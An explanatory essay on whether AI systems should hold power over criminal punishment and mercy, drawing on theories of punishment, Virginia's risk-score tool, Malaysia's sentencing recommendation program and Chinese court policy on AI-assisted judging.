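# Should an AI system be entrusted with punishment and forgiveness for a whole society?

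## Punishment, mercy, forgiveness and what it means to delegate them

Legal punishment is a burden that a state deliberately imposes on someone convicted of a crime, in response to the crime and to condemn it. Taxes are also a burden, but only as a side effect of raising money. Cities intend parking fines to be a burden, but not to condemn the driver morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) identifies the combination of deliberate burden and condemnation as the reason punishment is so hard to justify.

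Most societies leave decisions about punishment and mercy to people. Legislators fix penalties, judges choose sentences, and presidents and governors can pardon. Courts now also use programs that estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, propose a sentence or clear an old criminal record, and researchers have tested large language models (AI systems trained on text that produce text in reply to a prompt) as judges. Should an AI system go further, and hold moral judgement over punishment and forgiveness for a whole society? The answer depends partly on how well such systems perform and partly on the task, because punishing, sparing and forgiving are separate acts, and different people have the right to do them.

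### One burglary, five sentences

Suppose that a man of 24 forces the back door of an empty house one afternoon and takes a laptop and the owner's wedding ring. He is addicted to heroin and sells both by evening. The police catch him, a court convicts him, and a judge has to choose a sentence. (The sentence lengths below are invented for illustration and come from no guideline.)

A judge who sentences a burglar by desert looks back at the burglary. Retributivism, the theory behind this approach, holds that punishment is justified because the wrongdoer deserves it, and that the sentence must match the seriousness of the crime and the offender's blame for it. In England and Wales, the *Sentencing Act 2020* (2020) contains a version of this test, which requires a court assessing seriousness to consider the offender's culpability and the harm that the offence caused, or that he intended or could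 have foreseen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* describes two further checks. Sentences should be consistent with one another, so that the burglar gets about what similar burglars get, and more than a shoplifter. The scale as a whole should also be reasonable, since a country could rank its crimes correctly and still punish them all too harshly, for example by jailing people even for jaywalking. If the judge decides on twelve months this way, the chance that the burglar will reoffend plays no part in the decision.

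A judge who sentences for deterrence must choose a punishment unpleasant enough to discourage other people from burglary and this burglar from trying again. If break-ins are spreading through the district, the judge might impose two years as a warning. The evidence gives that reasoning limited support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that criminologists generally find that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the sentence. A deterrence theorist who accepts this finding ought to prefer a shorter term and more police, because the theory doesn't justify suffering that prevents no crime.

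Incapacitation means keeping the burglar where he cannot burgle houses, and it should last as long as he remains a threat. A risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to offend again or miss court, could determine almost the entire sentence. For the same burglary, a high score might mean four years in prison and a low score none. Rehabilitation aims instead to change what he wants to do. For a heroin addict, that could mean eighteen months of supervised treatment outside prison, with the length depending on his progress.

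The remaining justification for punishment is that it publicly condemns the crime. R. A. Duff, the most prominent defender of this view, regards crimes as violations of values that a political community shares. He thinks the community uses punishment to tell the offender that he has violated those values and to urge him to repent, with the unpleasant part, or "hard treatment", serving as a secular penance. For example, a judge might order a burglar to do 200 hours of unpaid work and explain from the bench why it is wrong to break into someone's home. Critics ask why the explanation would not be enough by itself. Duff answers that words without hard treatment would understate the wrong. Some who agree with him that punishment expresses censure still object to a state that tries to bring about repentance.

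Deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation all justify punishment by its results, so they could also justify punishing the innocent. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined a small-town sheriff who can stop a riot only by framing a man he knows to be innocent. If only results count, the sheriff should do it. Defenders reply that framing an innocent man would almost never produce the best results in practice. That is probably true, but it means the man is protected only when framing him would do more harm than good. Retributivists can rule out framing him because he doesn't deserve punishment, but they have difficulty explaining why the guilty deserve to suffer and how much someone should suffer for stealing a ring. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed an influential compromise in which the state may punish to reduce crime, but may never punish the innocent or sentence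 the guilty excessively.

English law does not rank the purposes of sentencing. Under the *Sentencing Act 2020*, a judge who sentences an adult must normally have regard to punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform and rehabilitation, the protection of the public, and reparation to the people affected by the offence. Judges balance these purposes case by case, and two judges may balance them differently. A program that calculates a sentence from the facts of a burglary also has to apply some balance among them, whether its makers chose that balance or the program learned it from past sentences.

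### Ways of holding back

People also have several ways of holding back from punishment and blame, which everyday English doesn't clearly distinguish.

An excuse removes the blame. If a dealer had threatened to shoot the man's sister unless he broke in, the burglary would still have been wrong, but not his fault. A court that let him go would be giving him what he deserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* lists coercion among the standard excuses, along with serious cognitive impairment and blameless ignorance.

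Mercy applies to people who have no such excuse. The judge finds the burglar fully to blame and thinks twelve months just, but gives him six because his mother is dying and he nurses her. Out of concern for him, she treats him less harshly than justice would permit. Philosophers, including retributivists, disagree about whether such mercy conflicts with justice. Retributivists who think desert sets only a maximum sentence can accept the six months, while those who think it also sets a minimum would say the judge has given him less than she should.

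Clemency is an official's power to pardon an offender or shorten a sentence. In the United States, the president holds this power for federal crimes and governors hold it for state crimes, so a governor might release the burglar after three months. Mercy is one reason to use clemency, but the governor could also release him only to free up prison space.

On the usual view, it is for the woman who owned the ring to forgive the burglar. On one common account, she does so when she gives up her resentment towards him while still believing that he wronged her and had no excuse. Some philosophers instead compare forgiving to cancelling a debt, because the victim releases the wrongdoer from having to go on apologising and making amends. If forgiving means giving up resentment, neither a court nor a computer can forgive, because neither feels any. If it is like cancelling a debt, a machine might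 be able to perform the act, but the debt is still the owner's to cancel. Philosophers use the term "standing" for the position that entitles a particular person to blame, punish or forgive. Many think that only the victim has standing to forgive, though some extend it to relatives or others with a close connection to the case.

In restorative justice, the offender, victim and community try to repair the harm done by a crime, often by meeting. For example, a burglar might sit down with the homeowner and a mediator, hear what the stolen ring meant to her, and agree to mend the door and repay her over a year. She may accept the money and still resent him. Many abolitionists, who think the state should not punish at all, want such meetings to replace punishment, but courts also use them alongside it.

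Now suppose that she does forgive him, a week before the sentence. The judge may still send him to prison. If he had libelled her, she would have decided whether to sue and whether to drop the case. But a crime is a public wrong, for which the offender must answer to the whole political community as well as to the victim. Her neighbours still have an interest in being protected from burglary, and her forgiveness does nothing to protect them. It also does not make the burglary less serious, so a retributivist judge has no reason to lower the sentence either. Some philosophers hold that forgiving partly means giving up further punishment, but a victim can give up only the punishment she controls, which does not include a prison sentence.

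With a pardon, by contrast, the governor cancels the legal consequences of the burglary and needs nobody's forgiveness to do so. The owner may resent the man for the rest of her life, and the pardon does not oblige her to stop. In 1977, the criminologist Nils Christie objected to this division of roles, arguing that the law "steals" conflicts from the people to whom they belong. He was writing about courts run by human beings, where victims have already lost to the state much of what people fear losing to a machine.

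### How much to hand over

A court can delegate sentencing to an AI system in four degrees. In the first, the system gives the judge information, say that four in ten offenders with the defendant's record commit another crime within two years, and she decides how much weight to give it. In the second, it recommends a sentence, say fourteen months, but she still chooses. In the third, its sentence takes effect unless she overrides it. In the fourth, its sentence is final, and nobody in the courtroom can change it. The same four degrees apply to clemency, where a system might describe a prisoner's record, recommend his release, release him unless an official objects, or release him with no official involved.

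A system that informs or recommends is advisory, because a human decides after seeing its output. When the system's output is the final decision, humans have delegated that decision to it. If humans can override the system, they still delegate the decision whenever nobody intervenes, which could be nearly every case.

These labels describe the rules, but practice can differ. English judges already have something like an override, even without a computer. They must follow any relevant sentencing guideline unless they are satisfied that doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. The more readily a judge uses that exception, the more she decides for herself. A busy judge who accepts every recommendation from a program has delegated her decision, even if the manual calls it something else.

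An AI system could judge a particular burglar or set the standard for burglars in general. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1955) explained the difference through a boy questioning his father. When the boy asks why J was put in jail yesterday, the father says that J robbed a bank, and a court tried him and found him guilty. When the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father says they do it to protect good people from bad people. A judge gives the first, backward-looking answer, and a legislator gives the second, forward-looking one. Rawls thought that much of the dispute between retributivists and their opponents came from mixing up the two jobs.

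A recent change in English law shows how much can be done through the second job. The *Sentencing Act 2026* creates a presumption that courts will suspend prison sentences of twelve months or less, so an offender normally stays out of prison if he keeps to the court's conditions. The Prison Reform Trust's *Sentencing Act receives Royal Assent* listed it among the provisions due to take effect around 22 March 2026. The burglar who deserves twelve months would fall just inside the limit and would probably stay at home, as would a great many people whose circumstances no legislator had looked into. This is leniency rather than mercy in the sense used here, because nobody acted out of concern for him in particular.

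An AI system that set sentencing standards would hold far more power than one that applied them. It would decide how burglary compares with fraud, how far deterrence should override desert and whether having a dying mother should reduce an offender's sentence, and every judge in the country would then sentence within the limits it set. Setting standards and applying them are also harder to separate for software than for people. A harsh judge affects the cases in one courtroom, but a single system that sentenced every burglar in a country would apply the same weights to all of them, and those weights would in effect be a national standard even if no legislature had voted for them.

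Rawls tested proposals to give officials new powers over punishment by asking how the resulting institution would run from day to day. He imagined one whose officials could secretly arrange the conviction of an innocent person whenever they thought it would benefit society. He asked what would check the officials and how the public could tell a real conviction from a staged one. He also insisted on knowing "who is to decide such matters, and by what authority". He had human officials in mind, but that demand applies at least as strongly to a machine.

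For an AI system, the question becomes whose values are built into it. They might come from the legislature, the company that built the system, the judges whose past sentences were used as training data, or members of the public who answered a survey. The choice could determine whether the burglar gets four years in prison or a place in a treatment programme.

Thoughtful people disagree over this burglary, and better information would not make them all agree, because they differ on what punishment is for. An AI system could side with the majority, average the answers or show the judge how opinion divides. Human courts leave room for some disagreement through appeals, dissenting opinions and uneven sentences. A drawback is that two men who did the same thing may serve different terms.

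A sentencing program may have no place to record a reason for mercy, such as a burglar's care for his dying mother. Her illness then could not affect his sentence. The program's designers could add a place for it, and every offender with a dying parent would receive the same reduction. That might well be fairer, but it would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary sentencing rule. The designers could instead leave mercy to a person who can override the program. Mercy would then depend on whether that person still looked closely enough at each case to notice the mother.

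## Risk scores in Virginia and leniency towards young offenders

Since July 2002, Virginia has given its judges a risk score for many of the people they sentence for drug crimes, fraud and larceny (theft). Being young raises the score, although judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Researchers have traced what judges did when the score conflicted with this tradition.

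### How the score works

In 1994, Virginia's legislature abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85 per cent of their sentences and lengthened the sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it wanted courts to punish some nonviolent offenders without sending them to prison. It asked the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to study whether a statistical tool could identify the least risky 25 per cent of prison-bound drug and property offenders, according to the Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The Commission began testing the tool in a few courts in 1997 and introduced a revised version statewide in 2002.

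Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe how the risk score works. The Commission took a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders, looked for characteristics that were associated with a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community, and gave each characteristic a number of points. The original list covered the type of offence and any additional offences, age, gender, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, earlier felony convictions and earlier terms in jail or prison. After a conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet and adds up the points.

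The Commission set a cut-off so that about a quarter of offenders would score below it. For those offenders, the officer ticks a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front page, under the sentence range from the state's guidelines. The alternative is probation or a shorter jail term if the guidelines call for more than twelve months, and a sentence without jail if they call for less. The officer leaves the box empty for offenders above the cut-off, and the ordinary range applies.

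The recommendation is advisory and easy to ignore. Judges must give written reasons for departing from the guidelines, but both diversion and the ordinary prison term count as following them, so a judge can refuse a recommended diversion without explaining why.

### The same theft at 19 and at 45

The burglar in the earlier example would get no score, because the tool does not cover burglary. Suppose instead that two men each walk into an unlocked office and steal an expensive laptop of the same model. Neither has a criminal record, but one is 19 and the other is 45.

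The younger man gets 13 points for being under 30, whereas five or more previous incarcerations would have added only nine. He could easily score above the cut-off while the older man scores below it. That forecast may be sound, because young people reoffend more.

A judge who sentences by desert would instead treat an offender's youth as a reason for leniency. People of 19 are more impulsive than people of 45 and more easily led by their friends, and their brains are still developing, so the younger thief is less to blame and deserves less punishment. Every American state accepts some version of this argument, since each has a separate justice system for people below a certain age, usually 18. This leniency traditionally ends somewhere in the early twenties, though, while Virginia's 13 points apply until 30.

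Judges may not notice the conflict. Stevenson and the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin have warned that a judge may take a high score as a sign of bad character when it is mainly due to the defendant's age. The judge would then unintentionally blame the defendant more for being young. *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), a summary of their argument by the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, cites a survey in which only 29 per cent of Virginia judges called themselves "very familiar" with the tool.

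### Choices made before anyone adds up the points

The makers of the tool had to settle several moral questions, including how to treat age and what to predict. The Virginia Code (2014) calls for an instrument that predicts the "relative risk that a felon will become a threat to public safety". The Commission instead measured new felony convictions, which can differ from the threat to public safety. Neither is a measure of what an offender deserves. A second conviction for drug possession counts as much as one for robbery, and a thief whom the police never catch counts as a success. The same conduct also leads to more convictions where police make more arrests.

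The cut-off came from the legislature's 25 per cent goal, so nobody had to decide how likely a new crime must be before prison is justified. The worksheet doesn't show the judge how likely a new crime is, because the score only ranks offenders against one another. On 1 July 2004 the Commission raised the cut-off by three points. Some offenders then received a recommendation in July that they would not have received in June, although what they had done and how dangerous they were had not changed.

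Any cut-off also produces two kinds of error. Some people above it go to prison even though they would never have offended again, and some people below it will commit another crime. Moving the cut-off reduces one error and increases the other. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of cut-off normative rather than empirical, and they see the same trade-off in the differences between strict and lenient judges.

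In Virginia both errors are common because the prediction is weak. Given one offender who was convicted again and one who was not, the score ranks the first as riskier about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Better software would not have helped much, since Stevenson and Doleac report in their *Online Appendix* (2023) that a machine-learning model they built with much more information, including race, reached 59 per cent.

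### What the judges did

Stevenson and Doleac matched the Commission's records of felony sentences to court records, which supplied race and gender. They then made two main comparisons.

For the first, they compared offenders who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were much alike except that one group had the recommendation box ticked. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, although judges followed it in only 44 per cent of the cases in which they received it.

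The second comparison tested whether the policy worked. Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences and reoffending changed around 2002 for offenders who were eligible for a score and those who were not. The tool was meant to reduce prison time or reoffending among eligible offenders, but it did neither. Judges gave somewhat shorter sentences to people with low scores and somewhat longer ones to people with high scores, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The main estimate in 2019 was that reoffending rose by about one percentage point, but other ways of measuring it did not consistently show a rise. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

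Age explains part of the failure. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23 than older ones. This held on both sides of the cut-off, including the high-scoring side, where judges diverted only 16 per cent of defendants overall. Their leniency only partly offset the score's effect on young defendants. After Virginia introduced the tool, young defendants' chance of imprisonment still rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by about 12 per cent.

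Stevenson and Doleac also simulated a Virginia in which every judge obeyed the tool. The relative chance of imprisonment for the under-23s would have risen by 15 points instead of 4, and their relative sentence length by about half (the 2019 paper gives 45 per cent in one place and 53 in another). In four alternative versions in the appendix, which define obedience differently, the rise in imprisonment is between 8 and 16 points.

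In the journal version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) reported that strict adherence to the tool would have meant less imprisonment overall, and three of the four alternative versions of the simulation gave the same result. The tool recommended keeping many people out of prison, and judges rejected more than half of those recommendations. If judges had always followed the tool, they would have been more lenient on average, but harsher on young offenders relative to everyone else. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation also shows slightly more reoffending, as one would expect when fewer people are locked up.

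The findings on race are less clear. The form does not ask about race, but black defendants scored higher than white ones, largely because of previous imprisonment, employment, gender and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial gaps across the state, but could not rule out a 12 per cent relative increase in black defendants' sentences. In the half of courts where judges responded most to the cut-off, black defendants' sentences lengthened by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants'. The Commission has since dropped employment and marital status from the form, and Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this changed sentences, racial gaps or reoffending.

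### Mercy or inconsistency

Whether the defendant was young, female or unemployed predicted the judges' departures. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges are inclined to show mercy in such cases. For example, a judge may feel for someone who steals because he is poor, or hesitate to take a mother from her children. The researchers also built a second risk estimate to test whether the judges knew something about risk that the form left out, and the departures did not follow it.

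That is plausible, but "mercy" is too broad a term here. A judge who spares the 19-year-old because he is less to blame is applying proportionality and correcting for something the tool leaves out. She shows mercy only if she thinks he deserves six months in jail but spares him because jail at 19 would wreck his life. The records show the sentence but not the reason for it. They don't even show whose reason it was, since nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and in many of those the prosecutor had helped settle the sentence beforehand.

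The same records support the case that the departures were inconsistent. With the score, the guideline sentence and the judge held constant, defendants under 23 received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older defendants', and Black defendants received sentences about an eighth longer than white defendants'. No theory of punishment or mercy supports the racial difference. A defendant's treatment also depended on the judge. In a statewide survey, half the judges said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38 per cent relied mainly on their own experience, including one who likened using the score to consulting a psychic.

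Research on bail has reached similar conclusions. Albright (2023) found that recommendations of leniency widened the gap between black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because decision-makers followed the recommendations unevenly. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) drew on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores selectively to justify punitive decisions before trial.

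For age, the first reading fits better. The departures run in one direction, appear at high and low scores alike, and follow a principle that legislatures accept when they set up juvenile courts. For race, "inconsistency" is too mild a word. The same power to depart from the score produced both patterns, so a state that abolished it would also lose the leniency towards the young. The state could instead remove the points for youth from the score, which would make an already poor forecast somewhat worse, or write a reduction for the under-23s into the guidelines. Either change would make the leniency more even and turn it into a rule, which is a problem only if mercy need not be consistent.

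Scores can also make leniency safer for the judge. Virginia has a separate tool for sex offenders, whose only direct effect is to permit longer sentences for those with high scores. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent after it was introduced. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they felt more comfortable releasing someone when they could point to a low score, because the public blames judges when someone they release reoffends but never hears about people they locked up unnecessarily. This may explain the fall, though the data cannot confirm it.

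### Overrides today

Virginia still uses the nonviolent tool, but the sentences in this study were handed down more than twenty years ago. By 2019, courts in 28 states were using some form of risk assessment at sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a company's secret risk score if it came with written warnings, but barred them from using it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The ruling does not bind Virginia, where the score is meant to influence that decision.

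A March 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on sentencing and pretrial decisions, and that judges often override them. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges made some decisions with a pretrial risk score and others without one. When they had the score, they followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, and they made errors about reoffending at the same rate as without it. Overrides vary in quality. In a study of 62 bail judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they considered aggravating circumstances that it could not take into account. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

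The review found no evidence that judges rely too heavily on these tools, which is some reassurance to anyone who fears that judges will let the tools decide for them. However, most of the evidence is American, and most of the tools are checklists much like Virginia's, which leave the judge to work out the sentence. Judges might find it harder to set aside a system that proposes a specific number of months, like those that courts in Malaysia and China have tried.

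## Sentencing recommendation systems in Malaysia and China

On 19 February 2020, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah, sentenced two men for possessing methamphetamine after a computer program had proposed a prison term for each. The program based its proposals on the sentences courts had given in similar cases, rather than on a risk score.

### How the Malaysian tool works

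Sarawak Information Systems, a firm owned by the Sarawak government, developed the tool with the judiciary and built it into the electronic court system of Sabah and Sarawak, according to *Malaysia* (2026), a country profile from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Bernama, the national news agency, reported in *Artificial intelligence to be introduced in Kota Kinabalu courts* (2020) that the tool at first covered only drug possession and rape. It was trained on cases registered in the two states between 2014 and 2019.

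In a drug case, the magistrate types in the weight of the drug and the offender's age, occupation, marital status and previous convictions, according to the news site SAYS. In a rape case, the inputs include the victim's age and whether the offender hurt her, Disruptive Tech Asia reported. The program recommends a sentence within a few minutes. In GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, a senior judge said that reading the files of earlier cases takes a judge at least an hour. At the first hearing, the recommendation appeared on the court's computers and on a huge screen in the courtroom, The Sun reported.

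The developers removed race from the algorithm to reduce the risk of bias. Chandran (2022) reported in *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think-tank, called such measures valuable but imperfect and thought five years of cases a rather small basis for the tool. The developers kept occupation and marital status, although Virginia's commission dropped employment and marital status from its form. A judge who sentences people according to what they deserve would have trouble explaining why either should matter here, since a bachelor who carries a gram of methamphetamine has done the same thing as a married man who does.

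### What the magistrates did with it

The Blavatnik School of Government describes three cases in which the recommendation is public, and a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, describes a fourth.

| Offence and court | Recommendation | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing 0.16 g of methamphetamine, Kota Kinabalu, 2020 | 9 months | 9 months |
| Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine, Kota Kinabalu, 2020 | 10 months | 12 months, reduced on appeal |
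| Causing hurt, Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | Fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit |
| Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine, Sandakan, appeal decided 2025 | 10 months | 10 months, upheld on appeal |

The man with 0.01 grams had a sixteenth as much of the drug as the other man in court that day, yet the program recommended a sentence one month longer for him. He was already serving eight months for another drug case, which may explain the difference. The magistrate added two months to the recommendation to deter others. A higher court later reduced the sentence without giving a reason, so nobody can tell whether it thought the program's recommendation was more appropriate than the magistrate's sentence.

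David Wong Dak Wah, then the chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, said of the tool, "I can assure you it will lead to consistency of sentencing," according to the technology site SoyaCincau (2020). Independent evidence for this is limited. The Khazanah Research Institute analysed cases from the two states and found that judges had followed the tool's recommendation in a third of them. In some of the others, judges gave lower sentences because of mitigating factors, and in some they gave higher ones because they thought the proposed sentence was too weak a deterrent. This shows how often judges followed the recommendations, but measuring consistency would require comparing how widely sentences varied before and after 2020.

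Hamid Ismail, who defended both men at the first hearing, argued that using the program at all was unconstitutional. The national newspaper The Star reported his argument in *Coded justice* (2020). Ismail relied on two articles of Malaysia's Federal Constitution. Article 5(1) forbids the state to take away anyone's liberty "save in accordance with law", and he pointed out that the Criminal Procedure Code makes no provision for AI in the courts. Article 8(1) guarantees equality before the law, though the program's supporters could cite it equally well, since they want courts to treat like cases alike. Ismail also feared that the recommendation would influence the magistrate even though she was free to ignore it. She replied that the program would help her decide, using data based on what both sides had argued, and went ahead with using it.

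Two years later Ismail was blunter. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he told Chandran, and young magistrates might accept its recommendation without question. If only a third of sentences matched the recommendation, most magistrates were not doing that, but the figure doesn't separate junior magistrates from experienced ones. Appeals don't necessarily test the program either. In the Sandakan case, the defendant complained that the ten-month sentence recommended by the program was excessive, but the High Court upheld it because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. On that approach, a magistrate who reasons properly can adopt a recommendation without anyone having to defend how the program reached it.

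It is unclear how widely Malaysian courts now use the tool. In July 2021 the federal judiciary announced a phased introduction in the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live, and courts in Kuala Lumpur began using it for 20 types of crime. The Bar Council, which represents lawyers, complained that it had received no guidelines and had no chance to collect its members' views. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) reported that the tool was still being introduced gradually across the peninsula in June 2025. But six months later, Chief Justice Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh said that the judiciary was still exploring the idea there, according to Malay Mail (2025). He said that judges in Sabah and Sarawak used the tool but were not bound by it.

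The Chief Justice has also said that such tools should have limits. In a 2026 speech, reported in Chinese in Malaysiakini's *司法机关将发AI新实务指示，规范律师法庭官员使用* (2026), he said that no computer program could look at the accused and temper justice with mercy. To show why discretion matters, he cited Malaysia's abolition of the mandatory death penalty in 2023, which allowed judges to consider the circumstances of each case.

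### Warnings for unusual judgments in China

Chinese courts have used similar tools on a larger scale. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (Rodger, Lensen and Betkier, 2022) mentions Chinese programs that predict the outcome of a lawsuit for the people involved, and others that recommend a sentence to judges based on a list of factors. Some courts also have software that compares a judgment with those in similar cases and issues a warning if it differs greatly from them.

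In December 2022 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued an opinion setting official limits on courts' use of AI. AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes, and judges may use its output only as a reference. Judges remain responsible for their judgments and may stop using the tools at any time. The opinion also encourages courts to adopt software that finds similar cases, to make judgments more uniform, and software that warns of unusual judgments.

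The Chinese tools are officially advisory, but the opinion lists the warnings among aids to court management, and a judge may find it harder to disregard a program when her superiors can see that she has done so. If she has to justify every sentence that triggers a warning, the usual sentence becomes easier to give than a merciful one, which is unusual almost by definition. The opinion is a statement of policy, so it does not show how often judges yield to this pressure.

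In 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a system that uses a language model to help judges work through cases and draft judgments. A judge who edits such a draft sees an argument for a particular outcome as well as the outcome itself, and may find it harder to reject than a recommendation that gives only a number of months.

### Predicting what a typical judge would do

Supporters of these systems want to address a real problem, which is that sentences for similar crimes can depend on which judge the court assigns. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (Ryberg, 2023) cites a four-year study in Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague gave in similar cases.

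The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao proposed a remedy in *Predicting Proportionality* (2018). Judges would record the relevant facts and the sentence in each case. Once there were enough cases, an algorithm would learn to predict the sentence from the facts. A judge sentencing a burglar would enter the details and see roughly what she and her colleagues had been giving similar burglars. She could still choose a different sentence, and Chiao would encourage her to do so in a highly unusual case. She would have to give reasons whether or not she followed the prediction, so that judges didn't simply rubber-stamp it, and her decision would be added to the data for future predictions.

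Suppose that four judges would give the burglar from the earlier example 6, 10, 14 and 18 months, an average of 12. After seeing a prediction of 12 months, they might instead give him 10, 11, 13 and 14 months. The average is unchanged, but the gap between the harshest and most lenient judge falls from 12 months to 4. Chiao expects this to please critics of judicial discretion, because sentences become less arbitrary, and its defenders, because judges remain free to decide. The prediction also reflects how judges already sentence rather than a company's or a legislature's view of what burglary deserves. In a country that trusts its judges, their habits are an attractive source for the system's values.

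The program handles mercy less well. Suppose the usual sentence for a burglary is twelve months, but one burglar in ten gets six because a judge takes pity on him. The average falls to 11.4 months. If the program has no field for a burglar's dying mother, it will predict about 11.4 months for the man nursing her and for every other burglar. Past mercy then shortens every burglar's recommended sentence by two or three weeks, though most had no special claim to mercy, while the man nursing his mother loses most of his reduction unless the judge restores it.

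### When the usual sentence is the wrong one

Ryberg's objection concerns the average sentence. If the burglar deserves six months, the four judges exceed that by 0, 4, 8 and 12 months without the program, a total of 24 months of undeserved prison. With the program, they exceed it by 4, 5, 7 and 8 months, which is also 24. The harshest judge's sentence is less unjust, but the only judge who gave the deserved sentence now gives four months too many. Ryberg concludes that a retributivist has no clear reason to prefer the narrower spread.

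This matters because many retributivists think courts don't usually give deserved sentences. Andreas von Hirsch, who did much to develop the modern idea of proportionality, held that prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes. Anyone who agrees with him must think a database of past sentences consists largely of mistakes.

One reply is that Ryberg counts every undeserved month as equally bad. If the twelfth undeserved month is worse than the first, sparing one man the twelfth does more good than imposing the first on another does harm. A simple way to represent this is to square each excess before adding them up, and the total then falls from 224 to 154. Ryberg considers the idea in a footnote and doubts that anyone has defended it. But Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, a chapter on the ethics of automated sentencing, reports that many theories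 of just sentencing hold that the wrong grows faster than the error, especially when the sentence is too harsh. If he is right, narrowing the spread of sentences has some value even when the average sentence is bad.

Another reply is that equal treatment matters for its own sake. If two burglars each deserve six months but one gets ten and the other eighteen, they can object to the unequal treatment as well as to the excess. Ryberg grants that this is appealing but asks how much equality should count against giving people what they deserve. If equality always came first, a 20-year sentence for one minor theft would require 20 years for the next. If desert always came first, the slightest improvement in how closely sentences match desert on average would justify any amount of disparity. The two therefore have to be weighed against each other, and Ryberg knows of nobody who has worked out how.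 This is a gap in the theory, though people often weigh values without a formula, as judges do every day.

Disparity may also undermine confidence in the courts. Ryberg accepts this for obvious patterns, such as harsher sentences for a minority, but thinks that scattered differences between judges may go unnoticed. Publishing a predicted sentence could make those differences much more visible. If a courtroom screen shows a prediction of twelve months and the judge imposes eighteen, the defendant will want an explanation.

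Better software would not settle the matter, because its developers can check it only against past sentences. Rodger and colleagues trained a simple model on 302 assault decisions from New Zealand, with sentences from zero to fourteen and a half years. On cases outside its training data, its predictions differed from the judges' sentences by 11.76 months on average. They point out that this does not measure the distance from the correct sentence, because nobody knows what that would have been. A model that predicted every sentence perfectly would have learned the judges' inconsistencies as well as their principles.

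Thomsen therefore calls training on past sentences "practically pointless". He would instead have programmers write a theory of just sentencing into the system. That avoids copying old mistakes, but someone then has to choose the theory, which gives up the main attraction of Chiao's proposal.

### When every court uses the same system

When courts share a sentencing system, its flaws can affect all of them. The Blavatnik School of Government notes that the recommendations for Peninsular Malaysia are based on cases decided in Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo. If judges there were unusually hard on some offence between 2014 and 2019, the tool would have recommended similarly harsh sentences to peninsular courts that had never been so severe.

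The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) examine this kind of repetition in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They argue that an arbitrary decision doesn't usually wrong anyone just by being arbitrary. An applicant rejected by one employer's software for an arbitrary reason can apply elsewhere, but she is shut out of a whole field of work if every employer uses the same software, or different software trained on the same data, and it rejects her for the same reason.

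The parallel with sentencing is imperfect, because a burglar cannot take his case to another court if he dislikes the first. But he can appeal, and an appeal is worth less if the higher court consults the same program. Courts may also consult it again if he reoffends. Creel and Hellman suggest introducing some randomness so that the same people don't lose every time. In a criminal court, that would bring back the disparity the system was supposed to remove.

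A shared system could also slow changes in the law. The human rights lawyer Charles Hector Fernandez told Chandran that sentences vary with changing times and public opinion. Chiao's proposal allows for this by adding each new sentence to the data, but judges will have seen the program's prediction before they choose that sentence. Suppose they come to believe that burglary deserves six months rather than twelve. If they go halfway towards the program's prediction of twelve, they will give nine. Once those cases have replaced the old ones, the program will predict nine and they will give seven and a half. They will get close to six eventually, but many burglars will have served extra months by then. If every judge follows the program, the sentence will stay at twelve.

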